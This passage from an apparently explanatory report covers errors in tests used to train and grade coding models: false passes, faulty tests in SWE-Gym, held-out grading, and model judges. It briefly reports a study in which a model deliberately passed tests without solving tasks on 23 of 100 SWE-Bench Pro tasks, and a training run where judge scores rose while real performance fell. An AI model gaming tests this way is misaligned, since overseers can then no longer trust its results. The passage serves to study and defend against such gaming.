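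The false passes in this experiment were mistakes the models already made before training, and they didn't become more common during it. On the most affected task, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. However, training on either set of tests raised the held-out MBPP score by less than three points, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce. Larger models might also find flaws in the tests that these models missed.

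Ye and colleagues did find a benefit from stronger tests. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on contest problems, about 4,000 of which had five tests or fewer. Adding Themis-generated tests improved results by 3% to 5% on average across HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. The models were larger and the problems harder than in the MBPP experiment, so false passes may have harmed training more.

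### Separating the two errors in SWE-Gym

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub issues used to train coding agents. Language models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, and a test counted as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a faulty test.

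The faulty tests were most common among tasks that seemed too hard. In a set of 512 training tasks, a test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding a sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model separately on the original tasks and on an audited set of the same size and difficulty. Training on the audited set gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Dropping the never-solved tasks from the original set gave no such gain, because those tasks mostly give every attempt a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from them. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, because their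 reward favours patches that happen to match a detail missing from the issue.

False passes were also common. The researchers found that at least 26% of the distinct passing patches broke existing behaviour, although when two human reviewers checked a sample of 15 cases, one confirmed only 10 and the other 12. Adding new tests that caught about a quarter of these patches did not detectably change the trained model's scores.

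This seems to contradict Rad and colleagues' finding that false passes do more harm. But the new tests left about three quarters of the known false passes in place, so the SWE-Gym experiment can't show what removing them all would do. The false rejections were also systematic, because they rewarded guessing the original developer's choices. For this kind of training data, the evidence favours fixing false rejections first.

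Models sometimes pass tests without solving the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model that tried to do this succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2. This result measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often models exploit them in ordinary use.

### Separate tests for feedback and grading

The simplest safeguard is to grade the final program with tests that played no part in choosing it or training the model. In Gozel's interval task, the visible tests and the judge gave the final programs an average score of about 0.97, but the programs passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. Only the hidden tests revealed the wrong code, though they didn't prevent its selection.

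The separation has to cover every choice, including which version of a model to report. A developer who saves ten versions during training and publishes the best score on the grading tests has used those tests for selection. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in the SWE-Gym study by using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to choose a version and reporting its score on 397 others. Plesner and colleagues used the same 90 problems for both purposes in some of their results, and acknowledge that this can inflate scores.

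Separate tests can still share a blind spot if the same person writes both sets.

### Stronger tests for accepted solutions

A developer can also run a larger set of tests on only the programs that pass the first set, which takes less computation than running every test on every attempt. With the checker from the start of this section and a task the model solves 1% of the time, only 11% of attempts need the extra tests. If those tests accept every correct program and reject 90% of the remaining wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 9% to 50%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because wrong programs that pass the first tests tend to have subtler bugs.

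If the first tests reject a correct program, adding more tests can't change that, and the new tests may reject other correct programs. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many valid alternatives a stronger set of tests still accepts, as well as how many wrong programs it rejects. In the SWE-Gym study, a new test had to accept the reference fix and every passing patch that the researchers hadn't labelled a false pass.

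Stronger tests can improve the code that a user receives when they are used to select programs, which separate grading tests don't do. But the selected programs then need different tests for an independent grade.

### Adding a model judge

A language model can review the programs that pass and catch mistakes that no test covers. It helps most if its errors differ from those of the tests, which isn't guaranteed. In Gozel's interval task, for example, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, pointed to the faulty line, described what it did and gave that line as a reason for a perfect score.

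Gozel then had the judge solve each task before seeing any candidates, and compare the candidates with its own solution. On the interval task, the number of wrong programs with high scores fell from 90 and 93 in the two runs to zero in both. On a duration-parsing task, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong.

Judges are also least reliable on hard problems, where false passes are most common. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* found that models struggle on harder problems whether they write tests or predict correctness directly, though combining the two worked better than either alone. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

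A judge can fail badly as a training reward. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model that predicted their results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and the judge's scores kept rising while real performance fell. Each result comes from a single run.

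A developer can check a judge before relying on it by having it solve some of the tasks and running hidden tests on its answers. For Gozel's four tasks, this cost about 15 pence with Opus 4.8, which solved the interval task in one of three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests.
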